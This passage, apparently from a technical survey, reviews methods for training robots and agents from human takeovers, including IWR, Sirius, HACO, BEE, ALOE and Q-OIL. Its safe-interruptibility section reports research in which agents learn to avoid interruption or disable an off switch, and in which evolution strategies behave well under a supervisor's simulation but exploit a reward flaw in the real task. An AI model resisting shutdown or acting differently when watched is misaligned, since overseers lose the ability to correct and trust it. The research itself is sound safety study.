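The correction depends heavily on the assumption of normal noise. In practice, z should also include something that affects the decision to take over but not the outcome, such as which overseer was randomly assigned to the run. Otherwise φ/Φ depends only on features already in the regression and is close to linear over much of its range, which makes it hard to separate selection from the ordinary effects of those features. The basic model covers only one decision and one continuous outcome, so a run with many chances to intervene and an outcome of success or failure needs a more complicated version. MILE also uses a probit model for the gate, but has no second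 equation connecting the gate's noise to the outcome.

### Intervention Weighted Regression

The weights that robotics teams actually use serve a different purpose. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) is the method behind the even split between takeovers and other steps that Mandlekar and colleagues used. Its training distribution is

q(s, a) ∝ α · ρ_I(s, a) + ρ_R(s, a), with α = |D_R| / |D_I|.

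D_I contains the takeover steps, D_R contains the rest, and ρ_I and ρ_R are their distributions. Each takeover step counts α times as much as any other step, so each group supplies half the training sample.

Mandlekar and colleagues derive this from the idea that the human edits the agent's experience. By taking over, the human produces a set of runs that earn more reward than the agent's own but remain close to them, and the agent then imitates the edited set. The formal objective for the human is

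maximise E_q[log R(τ)] − KL(q ‖ p_π),

where R(τ) is the return of run τ and the KL term measures how far the edited runs depart from those of the current policy. The target is therefore better behaviour than the agent's, and recovering what the agent would do alone is not part of the goal. The derivation does not determine α, which the team chose because an even split worked well across datasets.

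In the two-zone log, there are 37.8 takeover steps and 962.2 others, so α is about 25. It is the same in both zones, whereas inverse-probability weighting gives a takeover in mid-road at least nine times the weight of one near the edge. The share of the sample from near the edge depends on the choice:

| Sample | Share near the edge |
|---|---|
| All steps, unweighted | 10% |
| Takeovers alone | 95% |
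| Takeovers weighted to represent all errors | 69% |
| Takeovers weighted to represent all steps | 10% |
| IWR | 51% |

The unweighted log already has the right proportions because it includes every step. Giving takeovers more weight shifts the sample away from the agent's experience and towards situations where the overseer was alert.

This weighting can still improve learning. In mid-road, the log contains 16.2 errors that nobody stopped and only 1.8 corrections, so a learner that copies all steps equally trains on nine mistakes for every correction. IWR gives the corrections almost three times the weight of the mistakes. However, it can also let a few takeovers dominate training. After the retraining described earlier, the overseer takes over only 5.4 times in 1,000 steps, and in a dataset from that round alone each takeover would count 184 times.

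On the rod-threading task, IWR reached 87.3% success, compared with 75.3% for HG-DAgger and 74.7% for training on all steps without balancing. On the coffee machine, with three operators, it reached 87.5% against HG-DAgger's 69.6%. Each method had collected its own data, so the team also retrained every method on every final threading dataset:

| Training method | Data from HG-DAgger | Data from unbalanced training | Data from IWR |
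|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 72.0% | 81.3% |
| All steps, unbalanced | 80.0% | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| IWR | 87.3% | 84.7% | 87.3% |

With the data held constant, balancing added 7 to 10 points on two datasets and only about one point on the third. These figures are averages of three training runs by one operator.

*Data Retrieval with Importance Weights for Few-Shot Imitation Learning* (2025) presents a different method with the same abbreviation, which does estimate importance weights. It uses estimated densities to choose which existing recordings to add when a robot has few examples of a new task. The same technique could in principle reweight takeovers, because the density of all the agent's states divided by the density of takeover states is proportional to one over the chance of a takeover in a given state. But the method did not help when the learned representation of the robot's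 observations was not smooth, and takeovers would be sparse where the ratio is largest.

### Sirius

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, went further with a system called Sirius, which also uses the timing of takeovers. It divides the data into demonstrations, takeovers, the robot's ordinary steps, and the 15 steps before each takeover. Their operator took about two seconds to react, which corresponds to roughly 15 robot actions. Every step in class c gets the weight

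w = P\*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the class's share of the data and P\*(c) is the share the designers want. They set P\* to one half for takeovers and zero for the steps before them. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other steps fill the remainder. For an invented dataset, the weights would be:

| Class | Share of data | IWR weight | Sirius weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 0.56 | 1 |
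| Takeovers | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| Steps before takeovers | 5% | 0.56 | 0 |
| Other robot steps | 65% | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The formula looks like an importance weight, but it divides by the share of takeovers in the dataset, not by the chance of a takeover in a particular situation. An error that the overseer usually misses therefore gets no extra weight when the overseer does catch it. Dropping the steps before takeovers keeps the robot from imitating its own mistakes, but it also removes the experience that led to trouble, which makes the sample even less suitable for estimating how the robot would do alone.

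After three rounds on two simulated and two real tasks, Liu and colleagues reported success rates 8% higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on real robots. In simulation, performance peaked when takeovers made up half the sample. Removing the special weight for any one class reduced performance. One operator supervised each task, and each method had only one training run on the real robot, so the 15-step window and the 50% share may not suit other operators.

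They also tested which runs to delete when storage is limited. Deleting the runs with the fewest takeovers worked at least as well as keeping them all, even when only 500 of more than 3,000 runs remained. This kept the most useful examples for imitation, but it would add a second layer of selection to an evaluation because it discards the runs in which the robot needed the least help.

### Later comparisons

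Both methods have done less well in later studies, usually under conditions that suited them poorly. In the simulations by Korkmaz and Bıyık described earlier, IWR and Sirius matched MILE on the lunar lander but not on the three robot-arm tasks. Both methods normally start from demonstrations but had none here. When the team supplied some for the drawer task, the imitation methods became competitive with MILE, though they levelled off near the success rate of the expert who supervised them.

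Zhang and colleagues report a 75% improvement over Sirius on the box-arranging task where GAINS reached 94%. Their simulated tasks included no demonstrations either, and GAINS also learned from a reward for success, which Sirius does not use.

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared its system with Sirius over several rounds on four real tasks and reported that its success rate increased more than four times as much as Sirius's. But ARMADA detects failures automatically and moves the robot back to an earlier point before the human takes over. The two systems therefore collect different data, and the comparison does not test the weights by themselves.

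Balancing is still used, and Gu and colleagues found a way to limit its side effects. Humans controlled only 3.69% of the frames recorded while their robot learned to insert a screwdriver bit. The team sampled human and robot segments equally, which would make a human frame count about 26 times as much as a robot frame if segments were single frames. They also gave the network a label for who had acted, and set it to "human" whenever the robot worked alone. This let the network learn from the robot's steps without treating them as equivalent to the human's. In 20 test runs per version, task progress averaged 80.0% with the labels, 65.0% without them, and 67.5% when new training data came only from the human. The team trained only on successful episodes and acknowledges that this may introduce its own selection bias.

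Steps around a takeover can deserve extra weight when a robot is learning what to do, but less weight when it is learning how well its own policy performs. For value estimates, *ValueFormer* gives half weight to the steps from 1.5 seconds before a takeover until the operator returns control, because the actions during a takeover are the human's.

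## Off-policy reinforcement learning on mixed human and agent control

Importance weights become impractical over long runs because they multiply at every step. A critic that learns from one step at a time can work without them. A Q-value estimates the return after a given first action, so a recorded step shows what follows from that action whether the human or the agent chose it. Who was in control matters only for the next action, which the critic uses to estimate the rest of the return. Algorithms differ in how they pick that action.

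### Q-learning and Sarsa during a takeover

Suppose the car is 60 cm from the wall, steers slightly right and ends up 30 cm away, where the overseer takes over. The critic currently values the actions available there at 0.8 for steering left, 0.3 for stopping and 0.1 for driving straight on. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both move the value of "slightly right" towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken over all actions a′

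Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action the car carries out

Orseau and Armstrong also proposed Safe Sarsa, which draws a′ from the agent's own policy even when someone else is driving. Suppose γ is 0.9, the step itself earns no reward, and the agent alone would steer left 20% of the time and otherwise drive straight on. The targets are then:

| Algorithm | Overseer steers left | Overseer stops the car |
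|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Sarsa | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Safe Sarsa (average) | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Only Sarsa's target depends on what the overseer did, so a skilled rescue makes the drift look harmless, and an emergency stop makes it look worse than it would be for an agent that could recover. Q-learning's target is based on the best known behaviour from then on, so it can be too high for an agent that cannot yet recover. Safe Sarsa estimates what the agent would achieve with its present policy, as HIL-SERL's one-step update does.

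### Safe interruptibility and its conditions

Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats the shutdowns as part of the task, going outside is worth only 0.5 on average. It then learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from working outside.

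Orseau and Armstrong call an algorithm safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa have this property and that ordinary Sarsa does not. In their counterexample, an agent can stay in one place for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to another for a reward of 1 per step, where it may be forced into an action that gives no reward. With γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns to move.

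The proof for Q-learning works because its target contains no term for the interruption. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the estimates converge to the same values with or without interruptions. This requires several conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, each pair has its own entry in a table, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The state contains everything that determines what happens next. A driver who brakes for a cyclist the camera cannot see violates this condition.
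- The rewards are bounded, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed.
- The system carries out every action in every state infinitely often.

The last condition is hard to meet with a reliable overseer. If someone always takes over before the car can drive straight on at 30 cm, the entry for that action never changes. Orseau and Armstrong therefore have the agent ignore some interruptions at random. In one of their schedules, an interruption at step t takes effect with probability 1 − c/log t. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent ignores about 11% of interruptions at step 10,000 and still 7% at step one million, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not when a real car is near a cliff.

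Off-policy learning is not sufficient by itself. *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* proves that methods that learn from whole episodes can fail to find the correct Q-values when the behaviour policy changes between episodes, even if the agent experiences every possible episode infinitely often. The behaviour policy changes in takeover data because both the agent and the overseer's threshold for taking over change during training.

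### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt extended the analysis to any process that changes an agent's action before it takes effect, such as a human override, a safety filter or a damaged motor. They proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, a version of Safe Sarsa, learn the policy that would be best if actions were never changed. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the action it is choosing now, and sometimes no policy satisfies its equations. Evolution strategies, which test whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward, account for every override.

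The experiments compared the algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent's later actions mostly random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | yes | no |
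| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

Ignoring overrides during learning keeps the agent from learning to resist the supervisor, but also from learning to avoid damage to itself. No algorithm did well on both problems.

In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it do a real task, and aborted the task if the agent exploited a flaw in the reward during the simulation. Q-learning learned to exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor kept catching it. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable, although it earned less reward, because it makes the flaw obvious. But an agent that ignores overrides has no reason to stop proposing blocked actions, so the supervisor's workload may never fall.

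All these results assume that the log stores the action that the system carried out. Suppose it instead pairs the agent's proposal with the outcome of the human's action. If the overseer replaces 90% of attempts to drive straight on with a left turn, the recorded value of driving straight on is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

The true value is 0.1, and a left turn is worth 0.8. Q-learning cannot correct this error, because in such a log the road appears to turn the car away from the wall. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can use the same effect on purpose. If the log stored the action the agent intended after drinking the whisky, Q-learning would learn to avoid the bottle. Recording intended actions suits a motor that stays damaged, but not an overseer who will eventually leave.

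*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) identifies another logging problem in RL Token (RLT), a method that refines the movements proposed by a large pretrained robot model. RLT's policy receives the model's proposal as an input, but after a takeover the log replaces that proposal with the human's correction. The policy therefore trains on corrected inputs in situations where it will receive the uncorrected proposal once deployed.

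### Values for actions that nobody carried out

A neural network, unlike a table, estimates the value of an untried action from similar situations. If driving straight is worth 0.9 at 90 cm from the wall, the network might estimate it at 0.85 at 30 cm, slightly above the 0.8 for steering left. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the actions, so it takes the mistaken 0.85 and passes the error back to earlier steps.

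Without an overseer, the car would drive straight on and hit the wall, and the critic would lower its estimate for that action. When the car proposes driving straight on and a human steers left instead, the takeover prevents the crash but also keeps evidence of it out of the log, which gains only another example of a left turn. The critic's estimate for driving straight on could therefore remain unchanged after a thousand takeovers.

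Training can also become unstable when it combines estimates built on other estimates, data from a different policy, and a function approximator such as a neural network. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn about this combination, known in reinforcement learning as the deadly triad, in *ALOE*. Training on takeovers with one-step updates usually involves all three elements.

### Penalising the rejected action

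One solution is to treat the takeover itself as evidence about the missing value. In HACO, Li and colleagues add this term to the critic's training loss at each takeover step:

Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, human's action).

Minimising it lowers the value of the rejected action and raises that of the human's. In the example above, this would soon correct the order of 0.85 and 0.80. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, which holds down the values of actions missing from a dataset. These preferences replace a reward, and one-step updates spread them to earlier states, which is why the car learned to provoke takeovers when takeovers carried no penalty.

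Cars trained with HACO completed 83% of test drives on new roads after 30,000 steps of simulated driving, about 8,300 of them under human control. The closest ordinary reinforcement-learning method reached 82% after a million steps, with about 2,770 safety violations during training compared with HACO's 30. After 50,000 steps, HG-DAgger reached 4% and IWR 64%, although each was trained only once. Conservative Q-learning, which penalizes unfamiliar actions, reached 11% when trained on about an hour of recorded human driving, so the penalty was not enough without data from the agent's own mistakes.

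PVP also assigns high values to the human's actions and low values to the agent's rejected ones, and propagates these values to steps where the human did not intervene. Peng and colleagues, who developed it, assume that people always demonstrate the desired action and pay attention throughout training, and they report that poor human behaviour damages learning.

Both methods fill in the missing value at the overridden action, but the correction has the right sign only if the human was right. In the human data described earlier, at least three corrections in ten were no better than the robot's own action, and in those cases the penalty can push the critic the wrong way. Without a reward, this error could not be detected from the data. HACO shows a milder form of the problem. People usually slowed the car to rescue it, so the trained cars drove slowly and often gave way at junctions. Their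 test score, which includes a reward for speed, was 349, compared with 387 for the reinforcement-learning method with a similar success rate.

Neither method corrects for selection. An error that the overseer misses brings no penalty, and the one-step update treats it like any other step.

### Separate buffers and sampling ratios

HIL-SERL leaves the critic's loss unchanged but changes how often the critic is trained on each kind of data. It samples equally from two buffers, a scheme taken from RLPD, an earlier method for combining recorded and new experience. Takeovers are stored in both buffers, so a takeover step is more likely to be sampled than one of the agent's steps, by an amount that depends on the size of the buffers.

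Suppose the log contains 2,000 steps of demonstrations, 1,000 steps of takeovers and 9,000 steps by the agent. The demonstration buffer then holds 3,000 steps and the other buffer 10,000. Human steps make up 55% of each batch but 25% of the data, and training samples each takeover step 4.3 times as often as each agent step. Early in training, this exposes the critic to successes that the agent would rarely produce alone.

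If the values were stored in a table, the ratio of human to agent steps in the training samples would affect only the speed of learning. Each entry averages the outcomes of its own state and action, so sampling one entry more often does not change the average in another. A neural network shares parameters between states, so the ratio determines where it is most accurate. Oversampling human steps improves the fit where people acted but can worsen it in routine situations that the agent handled alone. It also adds no information about the actions that the overseer prevented.

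### Trusting some corrections more than others

The next group of methods does not assume that every correction is equally good. SiLRI, the method in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, learns a model of the human's behaviour and estimates its uncertainty in each state. It keeps the robot's actions close to the human's in states where people act consistently and gives the reward more influence where they do not.

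Zhao and colleagues argue that one level of trust per state is too coarse, because a person may place a gripper precisely in one direction and carelessly in another. Their method, BEE, starts with a pretrained robot model that stays fixed and trains a smaller policy to adjust its proposals. A separate correction model predicts how a human would change each proposal, with a mean and a standard deviation σᵢ for every dimension i of the movement. If âᵢ is the predicted human action and aᵢ the policy's action, the policy maximises its Q-value subject to

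(1/D) · Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ ε,

where D is the number of dimensions.

If the corrections to a robot's two joints have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, moving the first joint 0.1 away from the predicted correction gives a total of 0.5, while moving the second by the same amount gives 0.06. With ε = 0.3, the value the team used for one of its tasks, only the second movement is within the limit. A multiplier that varies with the state increases the penalty on the policy in states where it exceeds the limit. In recordings of people correcting a robot as it plugged in a phone charger, the spread of the corrections differed about threefold between joints, so the method's assumption held there.

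The team compared BEE with RLT, giving both the same starting model and the same amount of robot data. Each success rate comes from 60 trials:

| Task | Starting model | RLT | BEE | Human control, RLT | Human control, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hanging a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
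| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 26.2% | 27.4% |

Copying every correction could do harm, as when DAgger reduced success on phone charging from 90.0% to 63.3%. Replacing BEE's limits for each dimension with a single limit per state made no difference to success on phone charging, where there was little room for improvement, but greatly reduced it on the snack task. On that task, removing the model's proposal from the correction model's inputs lowered success even more than removing the correction model altogether. This supports logging both the model's proposed action and the human's correction.

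SiLRI and HIL-SERL scored zero on the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues tried them, with the operator in control more than 90% of the time. Both methods trained their policies from scratch, and a few dozen episodes of up to a minute each were hardly enough data for that. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well they use corrections.

BEE measures whether corrections are consistent, not whether they are right. An operator who always grasps an object in the same awkward way produces a small standard deviation and therefore a tight limit. BEE also has a selection problem, because its correction model trains only on steps that a human corrected, but the limit also applies at steps where the operator left the robot alone. At those steps, the model has to predict a correction that no human made. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model's uncertainty estimates are less reliable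 where corrections are sparse.

### Evaluating the current policy's actions

ALOE concentrates on the critic. Yang and colleagues argue that whole-episode returns and Sarsa-style targets both describe the mixture of old policies, demonstrations and human corrections in the replay buffer, and no robot can run that mixture as a policy. Such a critic may undervalue a recovery that the robot has only just learned, because earlier attempts from the same position failed. ALOE uses the same kind of target as Safe Sarsa, but applies it to sequences of h actions at a time:

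target = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1) + γ^h · Q(s_h, next sequence from the current policy).

With h = 50, a reward at the end of a 1,500-step task propagates back to the first step after 30 updates instead of 1,500. The intermediate rewards need no importance weights, because the Q-value applies to the whole sequence the robot carried out.

ALOE has two further features that limit extrapolation. It updates the policy using the lowest estimate from several critics. If two critics score an unfamiliar sequence 0.9 and 0.3 and a familiar one 0.75 and 0.70, the averages are 0.60 and 0.73, but the minimums are 0.30 and 0.70. The policy also learns only by imitating recorded actions, with more weight on those that the critic rates above the policy's usual behaviour. It therefore can't adopt an action simply because the critic overrates it, though the critic's own training targets still depend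 on its estimates for the policy's untried actions.

When a human takes over, ALOE ends the robot's part of the episode and counts that part as a failure, which prevents the rescue from inflating the value estimates for the steps before it. This assumes that the robot would have failed without help. The assumption is reasonable if operators step in only when the robot is about to drop a phone, but a nervous operator would cause many recoverable situations to be counted as failures.

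ALOE had the highest success rate on all four of the team's real-robot tasks, which included packing a phone and sorting products. On folding laundry, removing parts of the critic had these effects:

| Critic | Success |
|---|---|
| Full ALOE | 58.7% |
| Without the action as an input | 50.3% |
| Also with whole-episode returns | 45.0% |

The results fall in the order the argument predicts, but each figure has a standard error of about six points, so the 14-point difference between the first and last rows could be due to chance. In the team's comparison on phone assembly, ALOE also did better than RECAP, the method from the π∗0.6 report. The team shows an example in which RECAP's critic gave a high rating to closing the gripper without grasping anything.

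RECAP labels every human correction as good. This prevents a mistaken critic from labelling good corrections as bad, but it relies on operators to correct well. If an operator fumbles for several seconds before recovering, the fumbling is also labelled as good.

### Q-OIL's two critics

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL for imperfect corrections of this kind. It treats a takeover as a suggestion about where to explore and gives every human step a small bonus, b. The bonus makes the robot more likely to try what the human did, and the robot learns from the reward for completing the task whether doing so was a good idea.

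With a single critic, the bonus would spread backwards. Suppose a takeover lasts 40 steps, b is 0.025 and γ is 0.99. The bonuses add up to

0.025 × (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.83.

Once the robot had learned to follow the human's actions, the mistake that led to the takeover could gain nearly as much value as completing the task, which earns 1. Q-OIL therefore trains two critics:

task critic: Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

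optimistic critic: Q_opt(s, a) ← r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

In both cases, a′ comes from the robot's current policy. The policy follows the optimistic critic, but both critics estimate future value with the task critic, which contains no bonuses. A human step therefore gains at most 0.025, and the mistake before it gains nothing. The policy also has a weak incentive to imitate the human's actions directly.

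The size of the bonus limits the harm from a bad correction. Near the goal, where the value is close to 1, a bonus of 0.025 can make the human's action look better than one that is about two steps faster. Where the value is 0.3, the same bonus can outweigh a difference of almost eight steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues expect the bonus to fade as takeovers become rarer. But old human steps stay in the buffer with their bonuses, so the bonus for a particular action fades only when the robot starts taking that action without help.

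In simulation, success with two critics was stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, while a single critic failed at the higher bonuses. The team also varied the skill of the simulated overseer. With perfect corrections, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest overseers, who completed the tasks only 42% to 58% of the time.

Four people supervised two simulated tasks, lifting a block and moving a can, with six methods, for a total of 48 training runs. The methods were Q-OIL with and without its imitation term, reinforcement learning with an imitation term but no bonus, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF. Q-OIL reached the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the methods outside its family. HG-DAgger made some progress but copied poor corrections, and HIL-SERL and RLIF did not learn the tasks in the 8,000 or 12,000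 steps available. Short training favours methods that learn quickly at first, so the results don't show which method would be best after longer training. The comparison did not include PVP.

On a real robot arm, one person supervised three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10% to 50% higher than the baselines' and almost 30% less human effort. On the two-armed robot's tasks mentioned earlier, they fine-tuned a pretrained model and compared Q-OIL with the version that has no bonus:

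| Task | Test episodes | Without the bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle into a backpack's side pocket | 30 | 0% | 50% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 10 | 30% | 70% |

Both versions picked up the bottle much more reliably than the pretrained model, but only Q-OIL learned to stretch the pocket open and insert the bottle. This is the clearest evidence for the bonus, because the two versions otherwise learn the same way. The coffee result is weaker evidence, with only seven successes against three.

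Q-OIL reduces the damage from poor corrections and does not give its bonus to the mistakes before a takeover. It does not show what the action that the human prevented would have led to, so its task critic still has to extrapolate that action's value. Errors that the overseer misses produce no bonus or correction, so the robot can learn to avoid them only through the reward for completing the task.
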